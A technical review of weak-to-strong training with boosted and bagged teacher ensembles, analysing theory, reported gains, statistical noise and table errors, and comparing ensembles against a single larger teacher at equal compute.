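The teachers and every student trained on them give the same answers in both worlds, so a researcher with unlimited questions but no true answers can't tell which world is real. Training a student on Teacher 1 improves the student in one world and makes it worse in the other. The student's squared error is 2 with the best weights, 3 with the weights that suit the wrong world, and 2.25 in both worlds with equal weights. Equal weights therefore add 0.25 to the lowest possible error, and Li and Cai prove that no method without true labels can guarantee a smaller expected increase.

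If there are at least three teachers, and each teacher's errors are uncorrelated with the answers of the students trained on the other teachers, unlabeled data determine everything needed to choose the ensemble weights except one number. That assumption is doubtful when the teachers are copies of the same pre-trained model, because such copies tend to share errors.

### How a few true labels help

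Little information is missing, so a few true labels can supply it. For a linear student, training on a weighted mixture of labels gives the same result as training one student per teacher and mixing the students' answers with the same weights. So it is enough to train one student on each teacher's labels and then find the mixture of students that best fits a small set of questions with true answers, an old method called stacking.

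Li and Cai show that choosing the weights this way adds at most v²d/n to the expected squared error. Here n is the number of true labels, v² is a bound on the average squared label, and d is at most the number of teachers minus one. With five teachers and labels of +1 and −1, 400 true labels give a bound of 4/400, or 0.01. For comparison, always answering 0 would give a squared error of 1. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the student, but it assumes enough unlabeled questions to measure the students' answers precisely.

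The same labels could instead train the student directly, and which option is better depends on the number of labels. Suppose the noise in the labels has variance 1, the task requires the student to learn about 200 independent patterns, and the best mixture of five teachers leaves an excess error of 0.1. With 400 labels, Li and Cai's formulas give an excess error of about 0.11 for choosing among the teachers and at least 0.5 for training on the labels alone. The teachers' advantage ends at around 2,000 labels. These numbers are only a rough guide for real models because the formulas assume normally distributed features.

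### Vote weights and learned weights

AdaBoost and EnsemW2S give more voting weight to teachers that are more accurate on their weighted training data, so they would tend to favor Teacher 2 in the worked example, as accuracy weighting does. Even measuring accuracy perfectly on new questions would not fix this, because accuracy still counts errors that the student ignores.

Accuracy is sometimes a good enough guide. The two sets of weights coincide if inside errors and their overlaps are the same fraction of the total for every teacher and pair of teachers. Copies of one small model may come fairly close to this, since their errors are probably similar in kind. Accuracy weights are riskier when the teachers have different architectures or training data, which is also when an ensemble can gain the most from diversity.

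RAVEN's learned weights have a different problem, because they give more weight to whichever teacher best matches the student. The student can't reproduce a teacher's outside errors, so those errors count as a mismatch even though they don't harm the student. If the student could learn the task perfectly from true labels (A = 0), the squared-error mismatch with equal weights would be 9.31 for Teacher 1 and 0.56 for Teacher 2. Weight would then move to Teacher 2, which would remain the better match at every later step. If Teacher 2 ended up with all the weight, the student's excess error would rise from 0.31 to 1.

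This calculation is only an analogy because RAVEN uses cross-entropy and small steps. Its learned weights also beat equal weights in most of the published tests. But without true labels, RAVEN would learn the same weights in both worlds of the earlier example.

### What the linear theory leaves out

Full fine-tuning changes a network's features along with its final layer, so the student's features depend on the labels it trains on. Training one student on mixed labels is then no longer the same as mixing students trained separately on each teacher's labels. With five teachers, stacking would require five fine-tuning runs of the large model, plus another to train a single student on the chosen mixture. The ensembles in these experiments also add nonlinear steps to averaging. AdaBoost turns the vote into a yes or no, and EnsemW2S samples tokens and then selects an option.

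Under the basic formula, a student that could represent every pattern would also copy all of its teacher's errors and gain nothing. This doesn't match the evidence on language models, where Burns and colleagues found that larger students, which can represent more, copied fewer mistakes. What a large network learns before training stops probably matters more than what it could represent in principle. Li and Cai's more general formula covers linear students that learn some patterns only partly because they stop training early or use regularization (a penalty that keeps their weights small).

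Perfect labels may not be the best ones for a regularized student. Suppose the true answer is always 1 and regularization makes the student output half of whatever its labels say. With true labels it outputs 0.5, and with labels from a teacher that always answers 2 it outputs 1. A regularized student trained on a weak teacher's labels can therefore be more accurate than one trained on true labels.

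All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. In one ensemble they constructed, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when the errors were structured. They leave open how often real teachers make structured errors like these.

### Teachers that err like their students

The best evidence from real language models comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They tested whether a student gains more from a teacher that makes different mistakes from its own. Their similarity score compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

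similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that answer 70% and 80% of yes/no questions correctly would agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%, of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 81%, their similarity is (0.81 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' full version uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers and, on questions with several options, doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement.

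One study paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues used. It measured how similar each teacher and student were before weak-to-strong training, then how much the student improved on its starting accuracy. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, so students tended to improve more when their teachers were less like them.

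Much of this relation comes from accuracy. A teacher that is far more accurate than the untrained student has more to teach it, and the two models' answers differ more. After Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35 (p < 0.01), which accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. The 180 training runs share models and tasks, so they provide less evidence than 180 independent runs would.

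Goel and colleagues also looked at where the students' correct answers came from. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. Their teachers averaged 79.2%, and copies of the student model trained on true labels averaged 86.3%. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that the teacher got wrong and the copy trained on true labels got right, and 42.2% of those that the teacher got right and the copy got wrong.

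Goel and colleagues take the 42.2% as proof that the students learned things from their teachers that training on true labels had not brought out. Some of it may be ordinary variation, since two fine-tuning runs of the same model would also disagree on some questions. Goel and colleagues estimate that the students would reach 89.2%, almost three points above the usual ceiling, if they could combine everything that their teachers and the copies trained on true labels had learned.

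Their results are correlations, as they acknowledge. Showing that similarity itself reduces the gain would require making a model less similar without making it worse. They also used one teacher at a time, so applying the result to ensembles is a guess. If it does carry over, a boosted ensemble from the student's own model family is probably not the best choice, because reweighting the fine-tuning data leaves the shared architecture and pre-training text unchanged. The GPT-2 and Pythia experiments mostly paired teachers and students from the same family.

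Less similar teachers may also become harder to find. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult questions and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

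## What the reported gains amount to

Agrawal and colleagues ran the main test of boosted teachers that write their answers. With Qwen2.5 models, students trained on a boosted ensemble's labels beat students trained on one teacher's labels in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The baselines, the size of the tests and how the researchers chose the number of teachers make it harder to credit those gains to boosting.

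### Question answering and mathematics

The teachers were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, in ensembles of at most five, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B. On the random split, the teachers learned from half the questions and labeled the other half. On the easy-hard split, they learned from the easy questions and labeled the hard ones. The student trained on both halves, with true answers for the first and the teachers' answers for the second. The math-mc questions come with difficulty ratings, while a 160-million-parameter Pythia model rated the questions in ARC and QuaRTz. In a transfer test, the teachers learned from the easy math-mc questions, the student also trained on math-mc, and the models then answered the mathematics sections of MMLU.

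All these tests are multiple choice, including the mathematics. An answer counts as correct if the model assigns the right option a higher probability than the others, so the researchers did not test free-form reasoning, such as writing out a solution. They chose datasets with short answers partly because running several models at every token takes a lot of compute.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the 3B teachers and the 7B student.

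| Test | One teacher | Boosted ensemble | Student, true-labeled half only | Student, one teacher | Student, ensemble | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.02 | 57.04 | 56.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
| QuaRTz, random | 81.25 | 85.20 | 83.47 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| math-mc, random | 61.74 | 64.00 | 62.90 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| ARC, easy-hard | 43.00 | 45.76 | 45.42 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
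| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 80.99 | 82.02 | 82.48 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
| math-mc, easy-hard | 33.00 (doubtful) | 37.00 (doubtful) | 49.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |
| MMLU elementary | 71.43 | 73.28 | 73.57 | 73.91 | 76.19 | 75.66 |
| MMLU high school | 50.00 | 53.00 | 52.18 | 52.59 | 53.70 | 54.00 |
| MMLU college | 33.00 | 37.00 | 44.00 | 46.00 | 47.00 | 47.50 |

The paper has no such student results for the 1.5B teachers, only the gains of their ensembles. These range from 0.4 points on ARC (random split) to 6 points on high-school MMLU, the source of the abstract's "up to 6%".

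The easy-hard split barely made QuaRTz harder for Qwen. The single teacher scored 81.25% on the random split and 80.99% on the hard questions. Pythia-160M scores about 50% on these two-option questions, which is chance level, so it is a poor guide to which questions are hard for a much better model. On ARC, the split made a difference of 11 points.

### What the teachers' labels add

Most of the 7B student's improvement on QuaRTz came from true labels. The model scored 60.00% before any fine-tuning and 83.47% after fine-tuning on only the true-labeled half of the data. Adding one teacher's labels raised the score to 84.95%, and using the ensemble's labels instead raised it to 88.10%. The student trained only on the true-labeled half is the most useful baseline in the table because it never saw a teacher's label.

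One teacher's labels added nothing on the random split of math-mc or the easy-hard split of ARC. Their largest gain was 6.9 points, on hard math-mc questions. These students are not comparable with those in the original procedure, in which Burns and colleagues gave students no true labels.

It is also unclear what data the ceiling model trained on. Agrawal and colleagues define it as a model trained on the second half with true labels. In the random split, the halves are random samples of the same size, so this model should score about the same as the student trained on the first half with true labels. But the reported ceiling is 3 to 5 points higher on all three datasets. The ceiling model probably trained on both halves, which is the fairer comparison.

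If so, the students' gains are oddly distributed. On the random split, a teacher's test accuracy is a good estimate of its label accuracy, so the table above also shows how many wrong labels each step removed.

| Random split | Wrong labels removed per 100, one teacher → ensemble | Student's gain | Wrong labels removed per 100, ensemble → true labels | Student's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3.0 | 1.96 | 43.0 | 0.69 |
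| QuaRTz | 4.0 | 3.15 | 14.8 | 0.68 |
| math-mc | 2.3 | 2.10 | 36.0 | 0.87 |

On ARC, fixing 3 labels in 100 helped the student almost three times as much as fixing the remaining 43. Diminishing returns can hardly explain such a large difference. The ensemble may have fixed exactly the errors that the student would have learned, which Li and Cai's theory allows. A simpler explanation is that the boosted students' scores are somewhat too high, by chance or because of how the researchers picked them.

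### PGR depends on where it starts

On the random split of ARC, the single teacher scored 54.02% and the ceiling was 59.39%, a gap of 5.37 points. The baseline student closed 2.72 of those points, for a PGR of 51%. The boosted student closed 4.68, for a PGR of 87%. But the boosted student learned from the ensemble, which scored 57.04%. Measured from the ensemble's score, the gap was 2.35 points and the student closed 1.66 of them, or 71%.

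| Test | No teacher labels | One teacher | Ensemble, measured from one teacher | Ensemble, measured from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 38% | 51% | 87% | 71% |
| QuaRTz, random | 29% | 49% | 91% | 81% |
| math-mc, random | 28% | 28% | 79% | 53% |
| ARC, easy-hard | 30% | 29% | 45% | 17% |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 23% | 35% | 73% | 67% |

On hard ARC questions, boosting raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) from 29% to 45% when measured from the original weak teacher, which is how much of the original gap the whole procedure closed. Measured from the boosted ensemble, PGR fell to 17%, which reflects how much the student added to the labels it received. The student gained 1.28 points either way.

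PGR can be misleading in this design. The first column shows that a student with no weak supervision already recovers 23% to 38% of the gap, because it is a larger model trained on the same true labels as its teacher. In an earlier version of the work, Agrawal and colleagues called PGR "not very informative" because it can become very large or negative.

### How many questions the gains represent

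The main table has no error bars, and the researchers don't say how many runs it is based on. The number of test questions sets a lower limit on the uncertainty. Most scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,172 for ARC and 784 for QuaRTz, and the three MMLU sections have 378, 270 and 100 questions.

The boosted student answers 23 more questions correctly than the baseline student on ARC and about 25 more on QuaRTz (random splits), and about 9, 3 and 1 more on the MMLU sections. A boosted student beat its ceiling only on elementary MMLU, by 2 questions out of 378.

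If one of the two students is right and the other wrong on one QuaRTz question in ten, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the gain of 3.15 points is nearly three times that. On ARC, where both students are much less accurate, one question in five may be more realistic. The standard error is then 1.3 points, and the gain of 1.96 points is only 1.5 times that. None of the MMLU gains reaches 1.5 standard errors, even at one question in ten.

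These figures account only for chance variation in which questions are in the test. Scores also vary between fine-tuning runs of the same model, as the Pythia experiments show. The nine wins are not nine separate pieces of evidence, because the last four rows of the table appear to come from the same pair of students.

### Choosing the best round

In the 2024 version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues picked, for each task and not only for SciQ, the round with the best student. This favors boosting even if boosting has no effect, because the baseline is run once while the ensemble has up to ten rounds on SciQ and up to five on the other tasks. The best of ten equally good but noisy runs lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean, and the best of five about 1.2.

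The SciQ results show roughly how large this effect is, because the researchers published every round. Using the average boosted round instead of the best one lowers the student's mean gain from 4.3 points to 2.7 on the random split and from 1.4 to 0.3 on the easy-hard split. The average may slightly understate the method's gain if later rounds are really better, but a user who can't see the true answers can't pick the best student. The researchers also write that every boosted round beat the baseline, but their tables include exceptions. When GPT-2-large taught Qwen1.5-1.8B, for example, six of the nine boosted rounds did worse than the baseline on the random split.

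The 2026 version states that a validation set decides the number of teachers. That is the right rule, but it probably did not produce the paper's Pythia results, which are unchanged from the 2024 version. The ensembles of the 70-million-parameter model also vary in size with the student, with 3, 4, 5, 4 and 2 members for the five students. If the teachers' own validation accuracy had decided the size, it should be about the same for all five.

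The numbers are also identical across both Pythia datasets and both splits, for all 15 teacher-student pairs. Separate choices would almost never match this closely, so the researchers may have chosen once and reused the result. In that case the selection biases only one of the four sets of results, and the other three are more trustworthy than they first appear.

### Repeated runs with Pythia

The Pythia experiments are the best evidence on noise because the researchers ran them three times and published standard errors. They also published tables from a single run, where the gains were larger in all four settings. The table shows the student gain in percentage points, averaged across the 15 pairs.

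| Setting | Single run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| QuaRTz, random | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| ARC, random | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| ARC, easy-hard | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The introduction to the 2024 version reports average improvements of 3.34% on QuaRTz and 4.4% on ARC. Both are relative gains from the single run on the easy-hard split. The ARC gain is 0.9 points in that run and 0.5 points in the three-run average.

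Many of these models are no better than guessing. On the easy-hard split of ARC, every student scored between 17% and 25%, while guessing scores about 25%. When the 410-million-parameter model taught the 2.8-billion-parameter one, the student's score improved from 23.07% to 24.06%. This gain of about four standard errors is a real difference between two students, but both scored below the level expected from guessing.

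The QuaRTz pairs with teachers of at least 410 million parameters are more informative because those teachers' labels were mostly better than chance. The standard errors below combine those reported for the two students.

| Teacher → student | Gain, random split | Gain, easy-hard split |
|---|---|---|
| 410M → 1B | 0.2 ± 0.9 | 1.4 ± 0.7 |
| 410M → 1.4B | 1.4 ± 1.1 | −0.3 ± 0.8 |
| 410M → 2.8B | 3.3 ± 1.2 | 0.9 ± 0.5 |
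| 1B → 1.4B | 2.8 ± 0.9 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 1B → 2.8B | 2.5 ± 1.7 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| 1.4B → 2.8B | 1.0 ± 1.3 | 0.6 ± 1.0 |

Eleven of the twelve gains are positive, averaging 1.8 points on the random split and 0.7 on the easy-hard split. Only two are more than twice their standard error, and standard errors from three runs are rough. Unless selection produced these gains, the most natural reading is a small positive effect. The effect is smaller than the gain on Qwen, and smallest on the easy-hard split, which is meant to resemble the real problem.

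### The equal-vote test

To check whether the vote weights matter, Agrawal and colleagues also combined five teachers with equal votes, a method they describe as similar to bagging. The table compares the results for the 3B teachers.

| Test | One teacher | Five, equal votes | EnsemW2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.02 | 52.75 | 57.04 |
| QuaRTz, random | 81.25 | 76.02 | 85.20 |
| math-mc, random | 61.74 | 56.30 | 64.00 |
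| ARC, easy-hard | 42.92 | 43.00 | 45.76 |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 80.99 | 76.02 | 82.02 |
| math-mc, easy-hard | 50.16 | 50.02 | about 54 |

On the random split of QuaRTz, adding four teachers with equal votes lowered the labeler's accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, or 41 more wrong answers out of 784. EnsemW2S beat the equal vote by 9.2 points.

The comparison doesn't show that boosting beats bagging, because the five teachers seem to be the boosted ones with their vote weights set to 1. Each bagged teacher is a reasonable model of the whole task, but boosted teachers after the first concentrate on earlier mistakes and may do worse on ordinary questions. Equal voting gives them as much influence as the first teacher, which boosting isn't designed to do. A bagging baseline would retrain all five on plain resamples. When Sang and colleagues did this with GPT-2-small, the ensemble did better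 than the single model.

The test also changes both the number of teachers and their weights. The equal vote always uses five teachers, but EnsemW2S can stop at two or three, so the 9.2 points may come as much from leaving out bad teachers as from weighting them. In the Pythia runs the vote weights were almost equal. If the same was true for Qwen, the number of teachers would have to explain most of the difference. The researchers trained no students on the equal-vote labels, so the effect on students is unknown.

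### Numbers that disagree

Several published figures can't all be right.

- The main table gives the math-mc teachers 33.00% and 37.00% on the easy-hard split. The same two numbers appear in the college MMLU row, and the equal-vote table gives the single teacher 50.16%. The text reports ensemble gains of 3.7 and 4.34 points for the two teacher sizes, neither of which is the 4.00 in the table. The likeliest explanation is a copying error, and the true ensemble figure is probably about 54%. With a teacher at 50.16%, the baseline student's PGR falls from 82% to 53%.
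- The text gives the student's gain on hard math-mc questions as 1.17 points. In the table, the student improved from 55.86% to 59.74%, or 3.88 points. The figure 1.17 is the distance from the boosted student to the ceiling, so somebody probably subtracted the wrong pair of numbers. If the table is right, the abstract understates the method's best result.
- The text swaps the student gains on elementary and high-school MMLU. It also gives the ensembles' gains on elementary MMLU as 2.07 to 2.7 points, but the table implies 1.85 for the 3B teachers.
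- The equal-vote score on QuaRTz is 76.02% on both splits, although the teachers and the test questions should differ. One of the two is probably a copy of the other.
- The college MMLU ceiling is 47.50%, which a single run can't produce on 100 questions. It may be an average of several runs, although nearby scores look like single runs.

None of these errors changes the direction of a result, but they matter to anyone using the 3B math-mc figures and make the smaller differences in the table harder to trust.

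### Independent tests

No other group seems to have published a replication of EnsemW2S as of December 2026. The closest related work supports averaging teachers but not boosting them. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, prove that, on average over the randomness of training,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε

The misfit is how far the student's answers are from its teacher's. The remainder ε is zero when the student gives the average answer of all the teachers that could have produced that student. Unlike earlier results of this kind, this one doesn't require that the student can represent the true answer.

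Suppose the true answer is 1, and a teacher answers 0.8 or 1.8 with equal probability, depending on which random sample it trained on. Its average squared error is 0.34. A student that always gives the teachers' average answer, 1.3, has a squared error of 0.09. The reduction of 0.25 equals the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's answers. The student has removed the error that varies from teacher to teacher, but it is still off by 0.3, the teachers' average error.

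Xu and colleagues suggest that an ensemble can stand in for this average teacher, and they cite EnsemW2S and the work of Sang and colleagues as consistent with the idea. Their own ensemble experiment averages teachers trained on separate data, without boosting. The theory gives no reason to prefer boosting to a plain average, because it relies on teachers that differ by chance, whereas each boosted teacher depends on the mistakes of the ones before it. The weighting method of Cui and colleagues, which has been extended from classification to text generation, also combines teachers without testing boosting.

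### A checklist for a better test

A test that could settle whether boosted teachers help would meet these conditions.

1. Train one student on the true-labeled half alone and report it next to the others. If students get true labels as well as the teachers' labels, also run the experiment without the true labels.
2. Tune the single teacher as carefully as the ensemble, and train it on every answer token, not on a resample like the first EnsemW2S teacher.
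3. Include real bagging with the same number of teachers, and an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seed. Give both the same choice of ensemble size as the boosted one.
4. Include one larger teacher with the same total compute.
5. Fix the number of teachers before training any student, using the teachers' accuracy on held-out questions. Publish the results of every round.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with new seeds, including the training of the teachers. In the six QuaRTz pairs above, a student's score on the random split varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Reliably detecting a gain of 1 point, at two standard errors, would take about 16 runs of each method.
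7. Keep three separate sets of true labels: one for the teachers' weighted errors and vote weights, one for choosing settings, and one for the final test. The first two should come from questions that people could really label, which on an easy-hard split means easy ones.
8. Use tasks on which the teachers clearly beat guessing, and at least one on which the models must write out an answer.
9. Report the accuracy of the teacher, the ensemble, every student and the ceiling, and state which data the ceiling model trained on. If PGR appears, give it from both starting points.

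## One larger teacher at equal compute

A group with enough compute for four small teachers usually has enough for one model about four times as large. A boosted ensemble is therefore worth building only if it produces a better student than the larger model would. The published results mostly favor the larger model.

### Counting the cost

The compute needed to run a language model on a text is roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. Training on the same text takes about three times as much compute, because it also involves calculating how to change each parameter. The table compares T teachers of N parameters each with one larger teacher of M parameters.

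| Cost | T small teachers | One larger teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning compute | T × N, plus an error check after each boosting round | M |
| Labeling compute | T × N | M |
| Memory while fine-tuning | N | M |
| Memory while labeling | T × N, if all the teachers run together | M |
| Elapsed time for fine-tuning | T runs, one after another if boosted | one longer run |

The two options use equal compute when T × N is about the same as M. Agrawal and colleagues describe the compute requirements of EnsemW2S in much the same way. Masking doesn't shorten the training text, so every additional teacher requires a full fine-tuning run. Boosted teachers must train in sequence, whereas bagged teachers can train side by side on separate machines. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that using ready-made expert models could avoid this wait. But such an ensemble would not be boosted, since none of its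 members would have learned from the others' errors.

Boosting's clearest saving is in memory. Only one small model has to fit on the hardware during fine-tuning, so a group can boost small models on a machine that couldn't fine-tune the larger one. The machine can also load the teachers one at a time to produce yes/no labels. This is impractical when the ensemble generates labels token by token, because every teacher needs the token the ensemble just chose before it can continue.

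This comparison leaves out pre-training compute, which is reasonable when developers have already published both models, as they have for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen. Counting it would change the result, because nearly any ensemble of copies would then appear to need less compute than a larger model. Four copies of a 410-million-parameter model need only one pre-training run, while pre-training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same text takes about 3.4 times as much compute as that run. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions adds almost nothing to either total.

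Four 410M Pythia teachers have 1.64 billion parameters in total, close to the 1.4 billion of a single larger Pythia model. In the budget below, one unit is the compute needed to run a 1-billion-parameter model once over the training text. The budget assumes five epochs of fine-tuning, as in the Pythia experiments, and as much text to label as to train on.

| | Four boosted 410M teachers | One 1.4B teacher |
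|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.6 | 21.0 |
| Measuring errors | 2.1 | 0 |
| Labeling | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Total | 28.3 | 22.4 |

The ensemble takes 26% more compute than the single larger teacher. If the algorithm also trains a fifth teacher and drops it, the total rises to 34.9 units, or 56% more. The comparison therefore slightly favors the ensemble. Fine-tuning a 2.8B student would take another 42 units, more than either option, and the teachers' share of the total shrinks further as the student grows.

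### Small teachers against the next size up

Neither Sang and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues designed an experiment for this comparison, but both used teachers of several sizes with the same students, so their results can be combined. The table gives the SciQ scores from Sang and colleagues.

| Teacher | Total parameters | Teacher accuracy | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
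| One GPT-2-small | 124M | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| Three GPT-2-small, AdaBoost | 372M | 68.6% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
| Three GPT-2-small, gradient boosting | 372M | 69.5% | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| Seventeen GPT-2-small, bagged | 2.1B | 68.9% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| One GPT-2-medium | 355M | 69.4% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| Seven GPT-2-medium, bagged | 2.5B | 71.4% | 72.7% | 73.8% |

Three GPT-2-small models have about as many parameters as one GPT-2-medium. Combined with gradient boosting, they were also as accurate as GPT-2-medium, but their students scored 2.9 and 5.1 points lower. Bagging 17 copies used almost six times as many parameters as GPT-2-medium, and the XL student scored 68.2%, the same as with a single copy. The boosting results come from a separate experiment with a stronger GPT-2-small baseline, so the comparison is a little uneven. Still, no GPT-2-small teacher or ensemble in either experiment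 produced an XL student above 68.5%.

These results are a good reason to compare students instead of teachers. Li and Cai showed, for linear students, that teacher accuracy alone isn't enough to rank an ensemble against a larger model. Voting among the GPT-2-small teachers may mostly have canceled errors that the students would not have learned anyway.

Agrawal and colleagues' SciQ results are more favorable to ensembles. On the random split, the Qwen1.5-1.8B student scored 73.4% with the best boosted ensemble of GPT-2-small models, 72.2% with one GPT-2-medium teacher and 74.9% with one GPT-2-large teacher. But the 73.4% is the best of nine boosted rounds, and the average across rounds was about 71.1%. The nine ensembles averaged six members, or about 744 million parameters, close to GPT-2-large's 774 million. At roughly equal compute, the larger teacher was ahead by almost four points. A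 larger teacher didn't always help, though, as the same student scored only 73.3% with GPT-2-XL.

The Pythia experiments are the most direct test because Agrawal and colleagues ran them three times, always with the same 2.8B student. The table shows the student's accuracy in percent.

| Teacher | Total parameters | QuaRTz, random | QuaRTz, easy-hard | ARC, random | ARC, easy-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
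| One 410M | 0.41B | 55.74 | 54.47 | 31.15 | 23.07 |
| Four boosted 410M | 1.64B | 59.01 | 55.36 | 31.88 | 24.06 |
| One 1B | 1.0B | 61.52 | 58.08 | 32.14 | 23.75 |
| Two boosted 1B | 2.0B | 63.99 | 59.35 | 32.54 | 23.75 |
| One 1.4B | 1.4B | 67.94 | 62.46 | 32.42 | 23.49 |

On QuaRTz, the single 1.4B teacher beat the four boosted 410M teachers by 8.9 points on the random split and 7.1 on the easy-hard split. Each gap is about seven standard errors. Even the single 1B teacher beat the four, with about 40% fewer parameters than they have combined. Going from one 410M teacher to four boosted ones raised the student's score by 3.3 and 0.9 points, while switching to the 1.4B teacher raised it by 12.2 and 8.0. Two boosted 1B teachers also did worse than the 1.4B teacher, despite having more parameters in total.

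The ARC results show little difference between the 1.4B teacher and the ensemble. The 1.4B teacher was half a point ahead on the random split, about one standard error. The ensemble was 0.6 points ahead on the easy-hard split, but both students scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A 2.8B model trained on true labels reached only about 35% on the random split and about 26% on the easy-hard split, so even a perfect teacher could not have helped much.

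For Qwen2.5, Agrawal and colleagues did not train students on labels from the 1.5B teachers, so only the teachers can be compared. The boosted scores below are the single model's accuracy plus the gains they reported.

| Test | One 1.5B | Boosted 1.5B | One 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 46.0% | 46.4% | 54.0% |
| QuaRTz, random | 74.2% | 76.5% | 81.3% |
| math-mc, random | 47.2% | 49.4% | 61.7% |
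| ARC, easy-hard | 38.1% | 39.2% | 42.9% |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 72.8% | 74.5% | 81.0% |
| math-mc, easy-hard | 45.4% | 49.1% to 49.8% | 50.2% |

Two 1.5B teachers have the same number of parameters as one 3B model, and the ensembles could have up to five members. The ensembles still trailed the 3B model by 4.7 to 12.3 points on the random split. The results were close only on the hard math-mc questions, where boosting gained about four points and came within about a point of the 3B model.

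### The best case for ensembles

Boosted 3B teachers did much better against a single 7B model fine-tuned on the same true labels. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the ensemble beat this model even though their total sizes were comparable in most cases.

| Test | Boosted 3B teachers | One 7B model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 57.04 | 56.04 | +1.00 |
| QuaRTz, random | 85.20 | 83.47 | +1.73 |
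| math-mc, random | 64.00 | 62.90 | +1.10 |
| ARC, easy-hard | 45.76 | 45.42 | +0.34 |
| QuaRTz, easy-hard | 82.02 | 82.48 | −0.46 |
| math-mc, easy-hard | about 54 (published as 37) | 49.00 | about +5 |
| MMLU elementary | 73.28 | 73.57 | −0.29 |
| MMLU high school | 53.00 | 52.18 | +0.82 |
| MMLU college | 37.00 | 44.00 | −7.00 |

The ensemble won on all three random splits, by about 12 questions out of 1,172 on ARC and 14 out of 784 on QuaRTz. Neither gain is much more than 1.5 standard errors. The largest difference that looks reliable is the ensemble's loss on college mathematics, but that is 7 questions out of 100. The published 37% for hard math-mc appears to be a copying error, and if it is, that result would be the ensemble's best.

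Whether this comparison is at equal compute depends on how many teachers the ensembles had, which Agrawal and colleagues don't report for Qwen. Two 3B teachers would use slightly less compute than the 7B model, and five would use about twice as much.

The 3B ensembles compared better with a single model of the next size up than the 1.5B ensembles did, mainly because moving up from 3B improved accuracy less. On the random splits, one 3B model was 7 to 15 points more accurate than one 1.5B model, while one 7B model was only 1.2 to 2.2 points more accurate than one 3B model. Boosting added between 0.4 and 4 points in both cases. An ensemble can therefore match a larger model where accuracy has nearly stopped improving with size, for instance because there are too few training questions for the larger model to use its capacity. Anyone can check for this before boosting by fine-tuning one model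 of each size and comparing their accuracy.

The 7B model in this comparison is also the student. No larger student was trained on either set of labels, so it is unknown whether the ensemble's small advantage as a labeler would have produced a better student.

### Ensembles and larger models in general

Theory for simpler models also favors a single large model. A random-feature model turns each input into many numbers using fixed, randomly chosen functions and learns only how to weight those numbers, like a neural network in which only the last layer learns. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) considers a fixed total number of features split evenly among K such models, which all train on the same data and average their answers. It proves that the expected error on new data is lowest when K is 1 and rises with K, assuming each setup uses the best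 possible amount of regularization.

The reason is that averaging reduces only one kind of error:

ensemble's squared error = bias² + variance / K

Averaging several models reduces variance, the error that differs from one random model to the next. It can't remove bias, the error that would remain even after averaging all possible models of that size. A larger model can reduce both. Ruben and colleagues show that, when regularization holds the bias constant, making a model larger reduces variance faster than adding more models does.

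They tested this by sorting small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset into two classes, with 1,024 features in total split among K models. The error rose with K at every training-set size, most noticeably when each model had fewer features than there were training examples. The scaling law fitted to this task implies that doubling the width of a single model cuts the error by about 7%. Adding more models of the same size eventually stops helping, because it doesn't reduce the bias.

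Splitting does little harm when each model is already large relative to its data. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature models that can fit every training example. They proved that, without regularization, an infinite ensemble of these models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. A finite ensemble is likely to be close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. In their tests on California house prices, ensembles of small models differed substantially from the large model, but the difference shrank once each member had more features than there were training examples. They also describe a 2022 study by Abe and colleagues, in which four copies of an image network made predictions much like those of one wider network.

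The GPT-2 and Pythia ensembles clearly lost to a single larger model, although the second theory would predict a near tie. That theory may seem the better guide because fine-tuned language models can often memorize a small training set. One likely reason it fails here is that each random-feature model draws its own features, so an ensemble covers more of them than any one member does, whereas fine-tuned copies of one language model all start with the same features and pre-training knowledge. The larger Pythia model also had more capacity to learn facts from the same text.

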